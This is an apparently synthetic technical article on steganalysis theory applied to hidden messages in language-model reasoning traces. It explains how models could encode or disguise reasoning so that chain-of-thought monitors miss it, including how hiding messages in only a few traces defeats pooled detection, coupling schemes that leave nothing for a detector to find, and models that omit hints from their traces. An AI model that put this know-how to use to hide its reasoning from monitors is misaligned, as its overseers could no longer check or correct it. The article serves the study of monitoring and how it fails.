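# What steganalysis theory can certify about hidden messages in model reasoning

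## The problem of hidden messages in a model's written reasoning

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message in an ordinary carrier, such as a photograph or a letter, so that nobody notices it is there. Steganalysis is the study of how to detect hidden messages, whether or not they can be read. Much of the field developed around image and sound files, but in the 2020s researchers began to apply it to the text that a large language model writes while it works towards an answer. Developers, government testers and other AI systems read this text to check what the model is doing, and a model that could hide content in it would evade their checks.

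### How a model writes, and why people read it

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of a word. Given everything written so far, the network computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary. A sampling program draws one token according to those probabilities and appends it, and the network runs again on the longer text. Each run is called a forward pass. For a prompt $q$, the probability of a whole text $x_1,\dots,x_n$ is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

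$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid q)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(x_t\mid q,x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

At many positions several tokens are about equally acceptable, so the same thought can be worded in many ways. A hidden message could be encoded in the choice of wording. Each token also becomes input to every later pass, so the network can use its own text as a scratchpad, splitting a calculation too long for one pass into steps and writing down the intermediate results.

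A chain of thought, or reasoning trace, is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Models write one mainly because it improves their performance, as *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) explains, but another model can also read it. It is now typical for one frontier AI agent to monitor another by reviewing its actions and the text in which it plans them, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The hope is to catch an intention before the model acts on it. Such monitoring can work far better than watching actions and outputs alone, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint statement by researchers from several leading laboratories and institutes, recommended investing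 in the method but warned that it misses some misbehaviour and may prove fragile.

In *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) argue that a trace can also support a stronger inference. Some tasks take more steps of reasoning than a model can manage without writing them down. If a certain kind of harm requires such reasoning, and no such reasoning appears in the trace, then the model is not exercising the ability that the harm would require. For the inference to hold, they argue, a tester essentially only has to rule out that the model disguised the reasoning in a trace that seems to be about something else. They knew of no production model that had done this.

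The inference also assumes that the model needs to write at all, and that assumption has become weaker. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure that its GPT-6 Astra model is substantially less monitorable through its chain of thought than earlier models and can complete many more tasks without one. Astra also has much more control over what its trace looks like than two of its predecessors. Google DeepMind found no such rise in control for Gemini 4 Argon after accounting for trace length. Still, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which studied the same two properties, concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they grow more intelligent. A model could hardly hide anything in its trace without control over it, but having that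 control is not evidence that it does.

### The prisoners' problem

The standard picture of hidden communication comes from Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories, who published it in 1984. Two accomplices in widely separated cells can communicate only through messages that the warden's agents carry. The warden allows this because he hopes to fool at least one of them with a forged or altered message, but he reads everything and passes only what looks innocuous. The prisoners accept these terms because they need to plan an escape. To do so, they must hide information in messages that the warden reads and approves, using what Simmons called a subliminal channel.

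Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, recalled that he first conceived of the subliminal channel as a way to cheat in systems for verifying a ban on nuclear weapons tests. In such a system a third party, the host, can decrypt every message and confirm that it contains exactly what everyone agreed it should. Simmons pointed out that several ciphertexts might decrypt to the same approved message. The sender could then pass extra information to the intended receiver by choosing among them, and every message would still pass the host's check. He added that, under quite reasonable conditions, detecting that such a channel existed could be as hard as breaking the cipher.

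The same gap exists in ordinary prose. A monitor who finds every sentence in a trace sensible has checked the trace's meaning, but not why the model used one acceptable wording rather than another.

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) apply the prisoners' problem to reasoning in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*. They treat the model as both prisoners, "communicating with itself" through its trace. The roles correspond as follows.

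| Role | In the prison | In a reasoning trace |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The prisoner who writes | The model as it writes a token |
| Receiver | The prisoner who reads | The same model in a later forward pass |
| Warden | The official who inspects the letters (passive if he only reads, active if he alters them) | A human or AI monitor, or a program that rewords the trace |
| Cover | An ordinary letter | An ordinary trace |
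| Payload | The escape plan | Content that a reader of the trace would miss |
| Key | A secret the two shared before their arrest | The model's weights, the numbers that training has set |

The largest change is in the last row. Prisoners who did not agree on a key before their arrest cannot settle on one while the warden is watching. This problem does not arise for a model, because the sender and receiver run on the same weights, so any private convention in those weights is available to both from the start.

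The weights are an unusual secret, though, because the developer owns them and can run them at will but cannot tell from reading them which conventions they contain. The prison warden would be in a similar position if he could hand each letter to an exact copy of the second prisoner and watch what the copy did with it. Related models may also be able to use the secret. Anwar and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in a cipher, then measured how much worse other models were than this version at extracting a concealed item from the traces. The gap was smaller for readers based on GPT-4.1 than for readers based on the newer GPT-5. This might mean that models of one family share tendencies that help them decode each other's messages. It might equally reflect stricter guardrails in the newer models, an explanation that Anwar and colleagues also raise, so the result is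 weak evidence about how private such a key would be.

Other parts of the analogy fit less well. The classical warden knows what innocent letters look like, but there is no agreed sample of innocent reasoning, and real traces sometimes contain odd wording with no obvious cause. The prisoners intend to deceive, whereas a model could hide content without intending anything. Davies and Bearman warn that if developers penalise certain content in the trace during training, the model may learn to conceal that content without changing its behaviour. The prisoners also know their plan before they write, while a model may still be working out its plan as it writes.

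### Four ways for content to escape a reader

Steganographic messaging means using innocuous text to hide a value the writer already knows. For example, a model is given a number in its prompt and answers an unrelated question so that a second copy of the model can recover the number from the layout of the reply. The model only has to transmit the number, not calculate anything.

In encoded reasoning, the model calculates but writes in a form that readers cannot follow, without trying to make the text look innocuous. Anwar and colleagues trained models to track a series of coin flips while writing codewords in place of "heads" and "tails". Readers without the codebook usually realize that they cannot follow the text.

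Steganographic reasoning combines the two. The model computes step by step inside text that appears to be about something else. In one task that Schulz and colleagues set, the model writes what reads as a worked answer to an ordinary question, while the answer's surface form records which of five cups hides a ball after each move. A monitor sees a competent answer and has no reason to look further. The record counts as reasoning only if the model uses it to work out the ball's next position.

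Finally, reasoning may be missing from the text. For example, a model may adopt an answer because of a misleading hint in the prompt, then give plausible reasons for that answer in its trace without mentioning the hint. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) studies this kind of omission. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) tested open-weight models and found that in 11.8% of the cases where a hint had influenced the answer, neither the reasoning nor the final answer acknowledged it.

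When reasoning takes place inside the network and leaves no record in the trace, a perfect detector would correctly pass the trace, because it conceals no message. A certificate that a trace is free of hidden messages therefore does not show that the trace is complete. Two of the three forms of unfaithful reasoning that Davies and Bearman list leave no hidden message. One is rationalisation after the fact, where the model settles on its answer and then composes reasons for it. The other is text that serves as scaffolding, where the model needs the extra forward passes that come with writing, but the words do not reflect what those passes compute. Only the third form, steganography, leaves a hidden message for a detector to find.

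Steganographic messaging and steganographic reasoning also call for different tests. The model needs steganographic reasoning to reach its answer, so a tester might expose it by disturbing the text and checking whether the answer gets worse. A message meant for another agent or a later occasion may play no part in the current answer, and this test would then miss it.

Researchers do not consistently distinguish these terms. Anwar and colleagues use "steganographic" and "encoded" reasoning interchangeably. In an earlier experiment, Skaf and colleagues used "steganographic chain of thought" for what Schulz and colleagues class as encoded reasoning, because the reasoning was not disguised as innocuous text. The narrower usage is worth keeping because researchers have shown both messaging and encoded reasoning emerging when they train models against a monitor. A reader who takes "steganographic"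 loosely will conclude that disguised computation has emerged too, but the evidence on what models can do suggests that it is considerably harder to learn.

### What a tester could certify

Any test for hidden content can go wrong in two directions. A false alarm occurs when the test flags a trace in which nothing is hidden, and a miss when it passes a trace that carries a payload. Write the cover distribution, the probability distribution of ordinary text with nothing hidden in it, as $P_C$, and the stego distribution, that of text carrying a message under a hiding scheme $s$, as $P_s$. The two error rates are

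$$\alpha = P_C(\text{alarm}), \qquad \beta_s = P_s(\text{no alarm}).$$

The power of the test against $s$ is $1-\beta_s$, the probability that it raises an alarm when hidden content is present. Power and the false-alarm rate each mean little alone, because a test that never raises an alarm has no false alarms but also misses all hidden content.

Even a test with a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms if hidden messages are rare. If ten out of a million traces carry a hidden message, a test with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and a power of 90% will flag about nine of them, along with about a thousand traces that carry none, so fewer than one in a hundred alarms will be correct.

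A test has one false-alarm rate for a given kind of ordinary text, but it has a separate miss rate $\beta_s$ for each scheme $s$ a writer might use. A tester can measure $\beta_s$ only for schemes that someone has built. The conclusions a tester can draw from a clean result depend on which miss rates are known to be low.

The weakest conclusion a test can support is that a known scheme is absent. Suppose a developer fears that a model has picked up a particular set of codewords from its training data. The developer can check this experimentally by producing traces that use those codewords, measuring how often the test misses them, and then running the test on the model's own traces. The result does not show whether the model uses some other scheme.

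A tester might instead want to claim that every scheme in a stated class is absent or rare. The class could be defined by form, such as all schemes that do not survive rewording, or by effect, such as all schemes that raise the model's accuracy on a certain task by at least ten percentage points. This claim requires an upper bound on $\beta_s$ that holds for every scheme in the class. Testing a few examples does not establish this bound unless they include the hardest cases or a proof covers the rest. The claim includes "rare" because no finite sample of traces can exclude an event that happens once in a billion.

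The most ambitious claim is that the trace contains no hidden message. It has to hold for every convention a sender and receiver could share, including ones nobody has thought of, and for messages as small as a single bit.

Oversight does not always require ruling out every hidden message. For example, if dangerous reasoning is absent from the text, an auditor may infer that the model did not do any, and a few stray hidden bits do not undermine that inference. It fails only if the model hid the dangerous reasoning itself, so the relevant schemes are those that can carry such reasoning, whatever form they take in the text. Anwar and colleagues similarly argue that an auditor's job is to prevent particular harmful uses of hidden information rather than to detect hidden information in general. This goal is less demanding, but the tester must still show that the test has power against schemes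 chosen to defeat it. How much power any test can have depends on how far the stego distribution is from the cover distribution.

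## How well any detector can tell altered text from ordinary text

Suppose a model could write either "so" or "therefore" at one point in a trace, and in ordinary text it writes "so" 60% of the time. If the model instead uses the choice to transmit one random bit, it will write each word half the time. A warden who sees "therefore" then has only slightly more reason to suspect a hidden message, because 40% of ordinary traces have the same word there. Even a warden who knew all these percentages exactly could be wrong almost half the time.

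Steganalysis treats the warden's problem as a hypothesis test between the cover distribution $P_C$ and the stego distribution $P_s$ of some hiding scheme. Any detector, whether a word counter, a trained classifier or a human reader, divides all possible texts into a set $A$ that raises an alarm and the rest. Its false-alarm rate is $\alpha = P_C(A)$, and its missed-detection rate is $\beta = 1 - P_s(A)$.

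### The smallest error any detector can make

Total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. For two distributions over texts $x$, it equals half the sum of the differences in probability, text by text:

$$\mathrm{TV} = \max_A |P_s(A)-P_C(A)| = \tfrac12\sum_x |P_s(x)-P_C(x)|.$$

The limit on detection follows in one line. Adding the two error rates gives

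$$\alpha+\beta = 1-\big[P_s(A)-P_C(A)\big] \;\ge\; 1-\mathrm{TV},$$

because the difference in the bracket cannot exceed the largest one available. The best detector reaches this limit by raising an alarm on exactly those texts that are more probable under $P_s$ than under $P_C$. In the example, that means raising an alarm at "therefore". The detector then has a false-alarm rate of 0.4 and a miss rate of 0.5, which add up to 0.9, and the total variation distance is 0.1.

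If half of all texts carry a message, the detector's accuracy is $1-(\alpha+\beta)/2$, which is at most $(1+\mathrm{TV})/2$. Anwar and colleagues use the same formula. In the example, the maximum accuracy is 55%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

A warden may tolerate one kind of error less than the other. For any limit on false alarms, the best rule is to raise an alarm when the likelihood ratio $P_s(x)/P_C(x)$ exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more hidden messages but flags more innocent texts. Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, studied radio signals concealed in noise and pointed out that, at any threshold, the warden's power (the probability of catching a hidden message) exceeds the false-alarm rate by at most the total variation distance (TV). With a TV of 0.1, a warden who accepts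 1% false alarms catches at most 11% of hidden messages.

### Cachin's definition of security

Total variation distance is awkward to calculate for long texts or large collections of them. Researchers therefore usually work with relative entropy, also known as KL divergence:

$$D(P_C\|P_s)=\sum_x P_C(x)\ln\frac{P_C(x)}{P_s(x)}.$$

The logarithm measures how strongly a text favours the innocent explanation, and the sum averages this over ordinary texts. The result is zero only if the two distributions are identical. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. If ordinary text uses "so" and "therefore" in the ratio 60 to 40, choosing between them with equal probability gives a relative entropy of about 0.02 nats.

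Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, made this quantity the measure of a hiding scheme's security. His warden only reads the messages, and knows everything about the scheme except the secret key. A scheme is $\varepsilon$-secure if

$$D(P_C\|P_s)\le\varepsilon,$$

and perfectly secure if $\varepsilon=0$. The definition remains in use for text: *A Content-Preserving Secure Linguistic Steganography* (2025) adopts it unchanged.

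The definition is useful because it limits every detector at once, including those that nobody has invented. Cachin's argument rests on a standard result, the data-processing inequality: if the same procedure transforms samples from two distributions, the relative entropy between the outputs is no greater than that between the inputs. A detector is such a procedure. It reduces a whole text to a single bit, alarm or no alarm. An alarm has probability $\alpha$ when the text is ordinary and $1-\beta$ when it carries a message, so

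$$\alpha\ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\beta}+(1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{\beta}\;\le\;D(P_C\|P_s)\;\le\;\varepsilon.$$

Cachin drew particular attention to a warden who must never accuse an innocent writer. For this warden $\alpha=0$, which gives $\beta\ge e^{-\varepsilon}$, so the warden misses at least 98% of hidden messages from a scheme with $\varepsilon=0.02$ nats. If the warden accepts a 1% false-alarm rate, the inequality behind this bound still limits detection to about 4.4% of those messages, compared with the 11% limit from total variation distance alone.

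Some schemes meet this limit exactly. One example is a scheme that puts a string never found in ordinary text into 2% of the texts it produces, and otherwise writes ordinary text. The relative entropy is $-\ln 0.98$, again about 0.02 nats. A detector that searches for the string raises no false alarms and misses 98% of the messages.

Cachin also allowed for outside information that everyone knows, such as the day's news, by comparing the two distributions given that information and then averaging. For a reasoning trace, the obvious choice is the prompt, since a word that is ordinary in a trace about football may be odd in one about tax. If altered and ordinary traces answer the same mix of prompts, taking the prompt into account can only increase the relative entropy available to the warden.

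### From relative entropy to accuracy

Pinsker's inequality converts relative entropy into a limit on total variation distance:

$$\mathrm{TV}\le\sqrt{D(P_C\|P_s)/2}.$$

If $\varepsilon=0.02$ nats, the total variation distance is at most $\sqrt{0.01}=0.1$, so a detector can be at most 55% accurate when altered and ordinary text are equally likely. The choice between "so" and "therefore" comes very close to this limit. The scheme with the telltale string has almost the same relative entropy, but its total variation distance is only 0.02, so the best accuracy against it is 51%.

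Relative entropy therefore limits how well detection can work but doesn't guarantee that it works at all. In an extreme case, if a writer never uses a phrase that appears in 2% of ordinary traces, the formula divides by zero and the relative entropy is infinite, yet the total variation distance may be no more than 0.02. A tester who wants to rule out hidden messages needs an upper limit on the miss rate, but Cachin's inequality and Pinsker's give only lower limits on error. The tester can use them to prove that a detector must fail, but to show that one succeeds, the tester has to produce it and establish its error rates.

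The order of the two distributions also matters. Anwar and colleagues define $\varepsilon$-security with $D(P_s\|P_C)$, the reverse of Cachin's order. *Information-Theoretic Bounds for Steganography in Multimedia* (El-Arsh, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2022) also uses this reverse order when it limits what a sender can hide. Pinsker's inequality holds in either order because total variation distance is symmetric, but the divergence itself can differ greatly. The telltale string gives 0.02 nats in Cachin's order and infinity in the other, since ordinary text never contains it. Anyone comparing two published values of $\varepsilon$ should first check that they use the same order and unit.

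### What more text and more traces add

A trace contains many choices of wording, and the evidence from them accumulates. The relative entropy for a whole text is the sum of the contributions from its tokens, by the chain rule that *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) sets out for sequences in which each observation may depend on earlier ones. Each contribution compares the next-token distributions of ordinary and altered text given the text so far, averaged over ordinary text. *Anchored Sliding Window* (2026), a paper on hiding messages in model-written text, combines this sum with Pinsker's inequality to limit the total variation distance of a whole passage. For example, a scheme that contributes 0.00001 nats per token reaches 0.02 nats after 2,000 tokens, which limits a detector's accuracy to 55%. After 20,000 tokens it reaches 0.2 nats, and the limit rises to 66%.

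The same addition applies across traces. If a warden collects $n$ independent traces from one source, and each contributes $\varepsilon$ nats, the total is $n\varepsilon$. Pinsker's inequality stops being informative when this total reaches 2 nats, because it then permits a total variation distance of 1. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality takes over:

$$\alpha+\beta\;\ge\;\tfrac12 e^{-n\varepsilon}.$$

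For $\varepsilon=0.02$ and $n=100$, the two error rates must add up to at least $\tfrac12e^{-2}$, or about 0.07. The following limits apply to a warden who pools different numbers of traces from a source with the same $\varepsilon$.

| Traces pooled | Total relative entropy (nats) | Lower limit on false alarms plus misses | Upper limit on accuracy at equal priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 55% |
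| 10 | 0.2 | 0.68 | 66% |
| 50 | 1 | 0.29 | 85% |
| 100 | 2 | 0.07 | 97% |
| 200 | 4 | 0.009 | 99.5% |

Pinsker's inequality gives the limits up to 50 traces, and Bretagnolle–Huber gives the rest. *On f-Divergences* (2018) compared Pinsker's inequality with a slightly sharper form of Bretagnolle–Huber and found that they cross at 1.594 nats, or about 80 traces here. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) improved the factor of ½ in Bretagnolle–Huber to about 0.69, which raises the limit for 100 traces from 0.07 to 0.09.

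Real detectors may perform much worse than these limits allow. With 100 traces, a warden who searches for the telltale string misses the source with probability $0.98^{100}$, or 13%, and raises no false alarms. A warden who counts how often "therefore" replaces "so" does worse, with error rates that add up to about 0.3.

The inequality also gives a minimum sample size. *A Regime Theory of Controller Class Selection for LLM Action Decisions* (2026) uses it in this way for a different testing problem: to keep both error rates at or below $\delta$, a tester needs at least

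$$n\ge\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{1}{4\delta}$$

independent samples. With $\varepsilon=0.02$ and both errors at 5%, the minimum is 81 traces. The warden who searches for the string actually needs about 150, and the one who counts "therefore" needs about 265.

For very large samples the Chernoff–Stein lemma gives the exact rate of improvement. Hold the false-alarm rate at any fixed level, say 1%, and let $\beta_n^*$ be the lowest miss rate that any test on $n$ independent traces can achieve. Then

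$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac1n\ln\beta_n^*=-D(P_C\|P_s).$$

In the long run, each additional trace multiplies the miss rate by about $e^{-\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon=0.02$ that factor is 0.98, so about 115 more traces reduce the miss rate tenfold. No test can improve faster, and a warden who knows both distributions can improve this fast by using the likelihood-ratio test. The lemma is also a reason to prefer Cachin's order, $D(P_C\|P_s)$, when the false-alarm rate is held fixed. If the warden instead fixed the miss rate, the false-alarm rate would decline with exponent $D(P_s\|P_C)$.

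A scheme with $\varepsilon=0$ does not become easier to detect as the warden collects more independent traces, because $n\varepsilon$ is zero for every $n$. Every text has exactly the same probability under both distributions, so the likelihood ratio is always 1 and any detector's error rates add up to at least 1. The theory of perfect security covers the conditions under which such a scheme is achievable.

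With any fixed $\varepsilon$ above zero, a warden who sees enough traces will eventually detect the hiding, provided the source hides something in every trace. Cachin's result for repeated messages makes the same assumption, that the sender is either active throughout or inactive throughout. A model that hid messages in a random tenth of its traces would be much harder to catch. It would write "therefore" 41% of the time instead of 50%, compared with 40% in ordinary text. The relative entropy per trace would shrink by a factor of almost 100, so the warden would need roughly a hundred times as many traces. With the telltale string, which ordinary text never contains, using the scheme a tenth as often reduces the relative entropy only tenfold.

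### When hidden messages are rare

A warden who screens traces from many sources often has to judge each one separately because they cannot be pooled. Most alarms can then be false even when hidden messages are far more common than the ten in a million assumed earlier. Suppose one trace in 1,000 carries a message, and the detector has a power of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. Out of 100,000 traces, it flags 95 of the 100 that carry a message and 999 of the 99,900 ordinary ones, so only about 9% of its alarms are correct.

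Bayes' theorem gives the general rule. If $\pi$ is the proportion of traces that carry a message, the odds that an alarm is right are

$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}.$$

In the example, the odds start at 1 to 999, and an alarm multiplies them by 95. For an alarm to be as likely right as wrong, it would have to multiply them by 999, which at the same power requires a false-alarm rate below 0.1%. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here because this detector is right about 99.0% of the time, while one that never raised an alarm would be right 99.9% of the time.

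*Passing Covert Messages on Public Platforms* (Bauer, Howes and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example for social media. If a detector caught every hidden message but wrongly flagged 2% of normal posts, only 4.76% of its alarms would be correct. Hidden messages therefore become easier to pick out as more people send them.

By Cachin's inequality, a detector can reach 95% power with 1% false alarms only if the distributions of altered and ordinary text are at least 2.9 nats apart. For a scheme with $\varepsilon=0.02$, any test would need at least 146 independent traces to perform that well. On a single trace, a test's power would be at most 4.4% at the same false-alarm rate, and fewer than one alarm in 200 would be right.

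A second test on the flagged traces can remove most of the false alarms. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent of the first's, it would keep about 90 of the 95 correct alarms and only 10 of the 999 false ones, so about 90% of the remaining alarms would be right. Independence is hard to obtain from two detectors that read the same words, because an unusual but innocent turn of phrase that triggers a false alarm in one may well trigger one in the other.

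### What the bounds assume

All these limits apply to a detector that knows both distributions and has unlimited computing power. A warden with less knowledge or less computing power can only do worse, so the limits still hold. But it is hard to find the value of $\varepsilon$ to put into them. El-Arsh and colleagues assume that the warden knows the distribution of covers. Barni, Campisi and colleagues (2023), in *Information Forensics and Security*, a review of the field, observe that nobody knows this distribution perfectly for digital media. Anwar and colleagues argue that there is no agreed reference distribution for reasoning traces.

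A security figure is therefore only as good as the model of ordinary text it is based on. In Cachin's example, if ordinary messages were strings of random bits, an encrypted message would be indistinguishable from them and so perfectly secure by his definition, but no warden would let prisoners exchange random bits. For text, *Anchored Sliding Window* separates two distances. The first is between the text a warden expects and the language model's ordinary output, and the second is between that output and the version with a hidden message. The total detectable difference is at most the sum of the two, and research on hiding messages in text concentrates on the second. A scheme might barely change the model's probabilities and still stand out on a website where people write everything. When the warden expects text from that same model, as with a reasoning trace, the first distance could be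 close to zero, which favours whoever is hiding the message.

The limits also apply only to a warden who examines text. They don't restrict what a developer might learn by altering a trace and rerunning the model.

Multiplying $\varepsilon$ by $n$ also requires the traces to be independent, and a model with a fixed habit might violate this. Suppose it picks "so" or "therefore" in the usual 60 to 40 proportion in one trace, then repeats the same word in the next. Each trace by itself follows the cover distribution exactly, so a warden who reads them singly can do no better than guess. But two independent traces of ordinary text would differ at that point 48% of the time, and these two never do. The total variation distance for the pair is therefore 0.48, and a warden who compares them can reach 74% accuracy. The chain rule covers such cases if each trace's contribution is calculated given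 the earlier traces, but an $\varepsilon$ measured on single traces leaves out this dependence.

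## Why some hidden messages cannot be detected at all

Cryptographers know how to build a hiding scheme with $\varepsilon=0$, which defeats every detector that reads only the text. They can also build schemes that need only a short key. Text from these schemes differs from ordinary text, but cryptographers believe no computer could find the difference in a reasonable time.

### A game between a detector and a challenger

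*Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) defines security through a game that tests what an efficient detector can distinguish. A challenger secretly picks one of two machines. One returns ordinary text, and the other returns text with a message hidden in it under a secret key. The detector sends requests to the chosen machine, reads the replies and guesses which machine it is.

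The rules favour the detector. In the journal version of 2009, Hopper and colleagues let it know the hiding method, the conversation so far and the probability of every ordinary text. It even chooses the messages that the machine will hide. Only the key and the choice of machine remain secret. The detector's score, which cryptographers call its advantage, is

$$\mathrm{Adv}(D)=\big|\Pr[D\text{ raises an alarm}\mid\text{hiding}]-\Pr[D\text{ raises an alarm}\mid\text{ordinary}]\big|.$$

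The detector's score equals $|1-\alpha-\beta|$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are its two error rates, so guessing scores 0 and a perfect detector scores 1. If the detector had unlimited computing power, its best score would be the total variation distance between the two machines' replies. Hopper and colleagues instead limit its running time and the number of requests it can make. A scheme is computationally secure if every detector within these limits has a negligible score, one that shrinks faster than any fixed power of $1/k$ as the key length $k$ grows.

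### Why a detector would also break a cipher

Suppose a writer can use "so", "thus", "hence" or "therefore" at some point in a text, and each appears there in a quarter of ordinary texts. An ordinary sampling program could choose one by generating two random bits and looking up the word assigned to that pair. To hide a two-bit message, the writer encrypts it and looks up the word for the encrypted pair instead.

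Suppose first that the key is two fresh random bits, and the writer encrypts by flipping each message bit where the key has a 1. Any message is then equally likely to become any of the four pairs. Each word keeps its probability of 25%, so the stego and cover distributions are identical and the scheme has perfect security. The drawback is that each two-bit message uses up two bits of key.

Practical ciphers use a short key. Their output is not truly random, but cryptographers believe no efficient program can distinguish it from random bits. Hopper and colleagues define this property for an opponent who can choose the messages to be encrypted.

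The proof of security is a reduction, a recipe for turning any successful text detector into a successful attack on the cipher. The attacker receives a string of bits and must say whether they are random or encrypted. It looks up the word for each pair, runs the detector on the words and repeats the detector's verdict. If the bits are random, the detector has read ordinary text, and if they are encrypted, it has read text with a hidden message. The attacker therefore scores exactly as well against the cipher as the detector does against the text:

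$$\mathrm{Adv}_{\text{cipher}}(\text{attacker})=\mathrm{Adv}_{\text{text}}(\text{detector}).$$

A detector that scores 0.1 would give an attack with the same score on a cipher whose best known attacks score almost zero. The argument applies to every efficient detector because it does not depend on how the detector works.

In real text, the possible next words are seldom equally likely. The general construction by Hopper and colleagues uses rejection sampling, in which the sender draws a piece of ordinary text and a keyed function determines whether to keep it or discard it and draw again. If that function were truly random, the text sent would follow the cover distribution exactly, so a detector could succeed only by distinguishing the keyed function from a random one.

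The construction works only if at least one message in every batch of a fixed size has a probable alternative. The sender must also be able to draw independent samples of what it would ordinarily say next. Hopper and colleagues caution that their proofs hold only if this sampling is perfect. A person might fail to produce independent samples, and a real warden would exploit that failure.

They also proved that, given the ability to sample ordinary text, secure schemes exist if and only if one-way functions do. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert. Nobody has proved that any exist, since a proof would settle the P versus NP problem, but most modern cryptography depends on them. If every hiding scheme had an efficient detector, there would be no one-way functions, and most modern cryptography would be insecure.

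### Perfect security when the words are not equally likely

In the earlier example, hiding a bit in the choice between "so" and "therefore" changed their proportions from 60:40 to 50:50. The sender can avoid this change by randomising part of the choice. The table gives the joint probability of each pair of encrypted bit and word.

| Encrypted bit | "so" | "therefore" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
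| 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |

Suppose a sender ordinarily writes "so" 60% of the time and "therefore" 40% of the time. To hide a 0, it always writes "so". To hide a 1, it writes "therefore" four times out of five and "so" otherwise. Encrypted bits are equally often 0 and 1, which keeps both words in their ordinary proportions, and no detector can do better than guess. "Therefore" always means 1, but "so" means 0 only five times out of six, and the receiver then needs more words to be sure of the bit.

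A table like this is a coupling, which is a joint distribution whose row and column totals match two given distributions. *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling* (Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues, 2022) proves that a hiding procedure is perfectly secure if and only if it comes from a coupling of the encrypted messages with the cover distribution. This is because any hiding procedure specifies how probable each text is for each encrypted message. Averaging over the messages gives the column totals, which are the stego distribution, and perfect security means that these totals equal the cover distribution.

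Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested a scheme of this type by hiding random 80-bit strings in the output of GPT-2, an early language model, and of models that generate speech and images. The measured divergence from ordinary output was no larger than the computer's rounding error. Three earlier methods generally produced divergences many orders of magnitude larger. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) reports that the scheme makes some decoding errors and is slow when the vocabulary is large.

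According to Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, the guarantee assumes that the sender and receiver know the cover distribution exactly and share a key, that the sender has a private source of randomness, and that the warden does not alter the text. They consider exact knowledge of the cover distribution often unrealistic, because even good generative models only approximate what people write and normal content changes over time.

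### Undetectable watermarks for language models

A watermark is a hidden signal that identifies text as the output of a particular model. It is about the smallest possible hidden message, because it tells someone with the secret key only where the text came from. *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) proves that, if one-way functions exist, any language model can carry a watermark that nobody can efficiently detect without the key.

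Their detector may send any prompts it likes, choosing each in the light of earlier replies, and may query the original model for comparison. Write $M$ for the original model and $W$ for the watermarked version. The watermark is undetectable if every efficient detector $D$ satisfies

$$\big|\Pr[D^{M,M}=1]-\Pr[D^{M,W}=1]\big|\le\mathrm{negl}(\lambda),$$

where the superscripts show which two systems $D$ can query, an output of 1 is an alarm, and $\mathrm{negl}(\lambda)$ is a quantity that becomes negligible as the key length $\lambda$ grows. Repeated sampling of the same prompt is therefore no help to this detector.

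The holder of the key can recognise a reply only if producing it took enough randomness. Christ and colleagues measure this by the reply's empirical entropy,

$$H_e(x)=-\log_2 P(x\mid q),$$

the number of random bits needed to draw reply $x$ to prompt $q$. A choice among four equally likely words uses two bits, and a reply that the model was certain to give uses none. For their scheme, a reply of length $L$ needs an empirical entropy of the order of $\lambda\sqrt L$. The requirement grows more slowly than the text, so a long reply needs less randomness per token than a short one.

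Any undetectable scheme needs some requirement of this kind. A reply with ten bits of empirical entropy turns up about once in every 1,000 samples, so a detector can measure how often it appears and notice a change. Christ and colleagues proved that if a scheme marks a non-negligible share of replies whose empirical entropy is at most $t$ bits, a detector can expose it with effort that grows exponentially in $t$.

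The key has to be secret and long. A detector with unlimited computing power could collect a moderate number of replies and try every possible key, so the guarantee holds only against detectors with limited computing power. Trying every 128-bit key would take about $3\times10^{38}$ attempts. A sender who never reuses any part of a long random key can achieve perfect security, even against a detector with unlimited computing power, but only for a limited number of replies.

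### Whether a reasoning model meets the conditions

Whoever runs a language model's sampling software has the exact probability of every possible next token, and so knows the cover distribution exactly when the warden expects text from that model. A network that has learned to hide messages has a harder task, because learning has changed its probabilities and it must reproduce the ones it would otherwise have had. Small errors add up over many tokens, so a warden who knew those probabilities would eventually notice the errors. An imperfect sender might still escape a warden who did not know the probabilities, but the theorems do not assume that the warden lacks this knowledge.

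Reasoning traces usually contain enough entropy for at least a short message. One exception is when the software always takes the most probable token. Each prompt then has only one possible trace, so a warden who knows that trace can see any alteration. A developer who records the token probabilities can calculate the empirical entropy of any trace, which measures how much randomness went into it.

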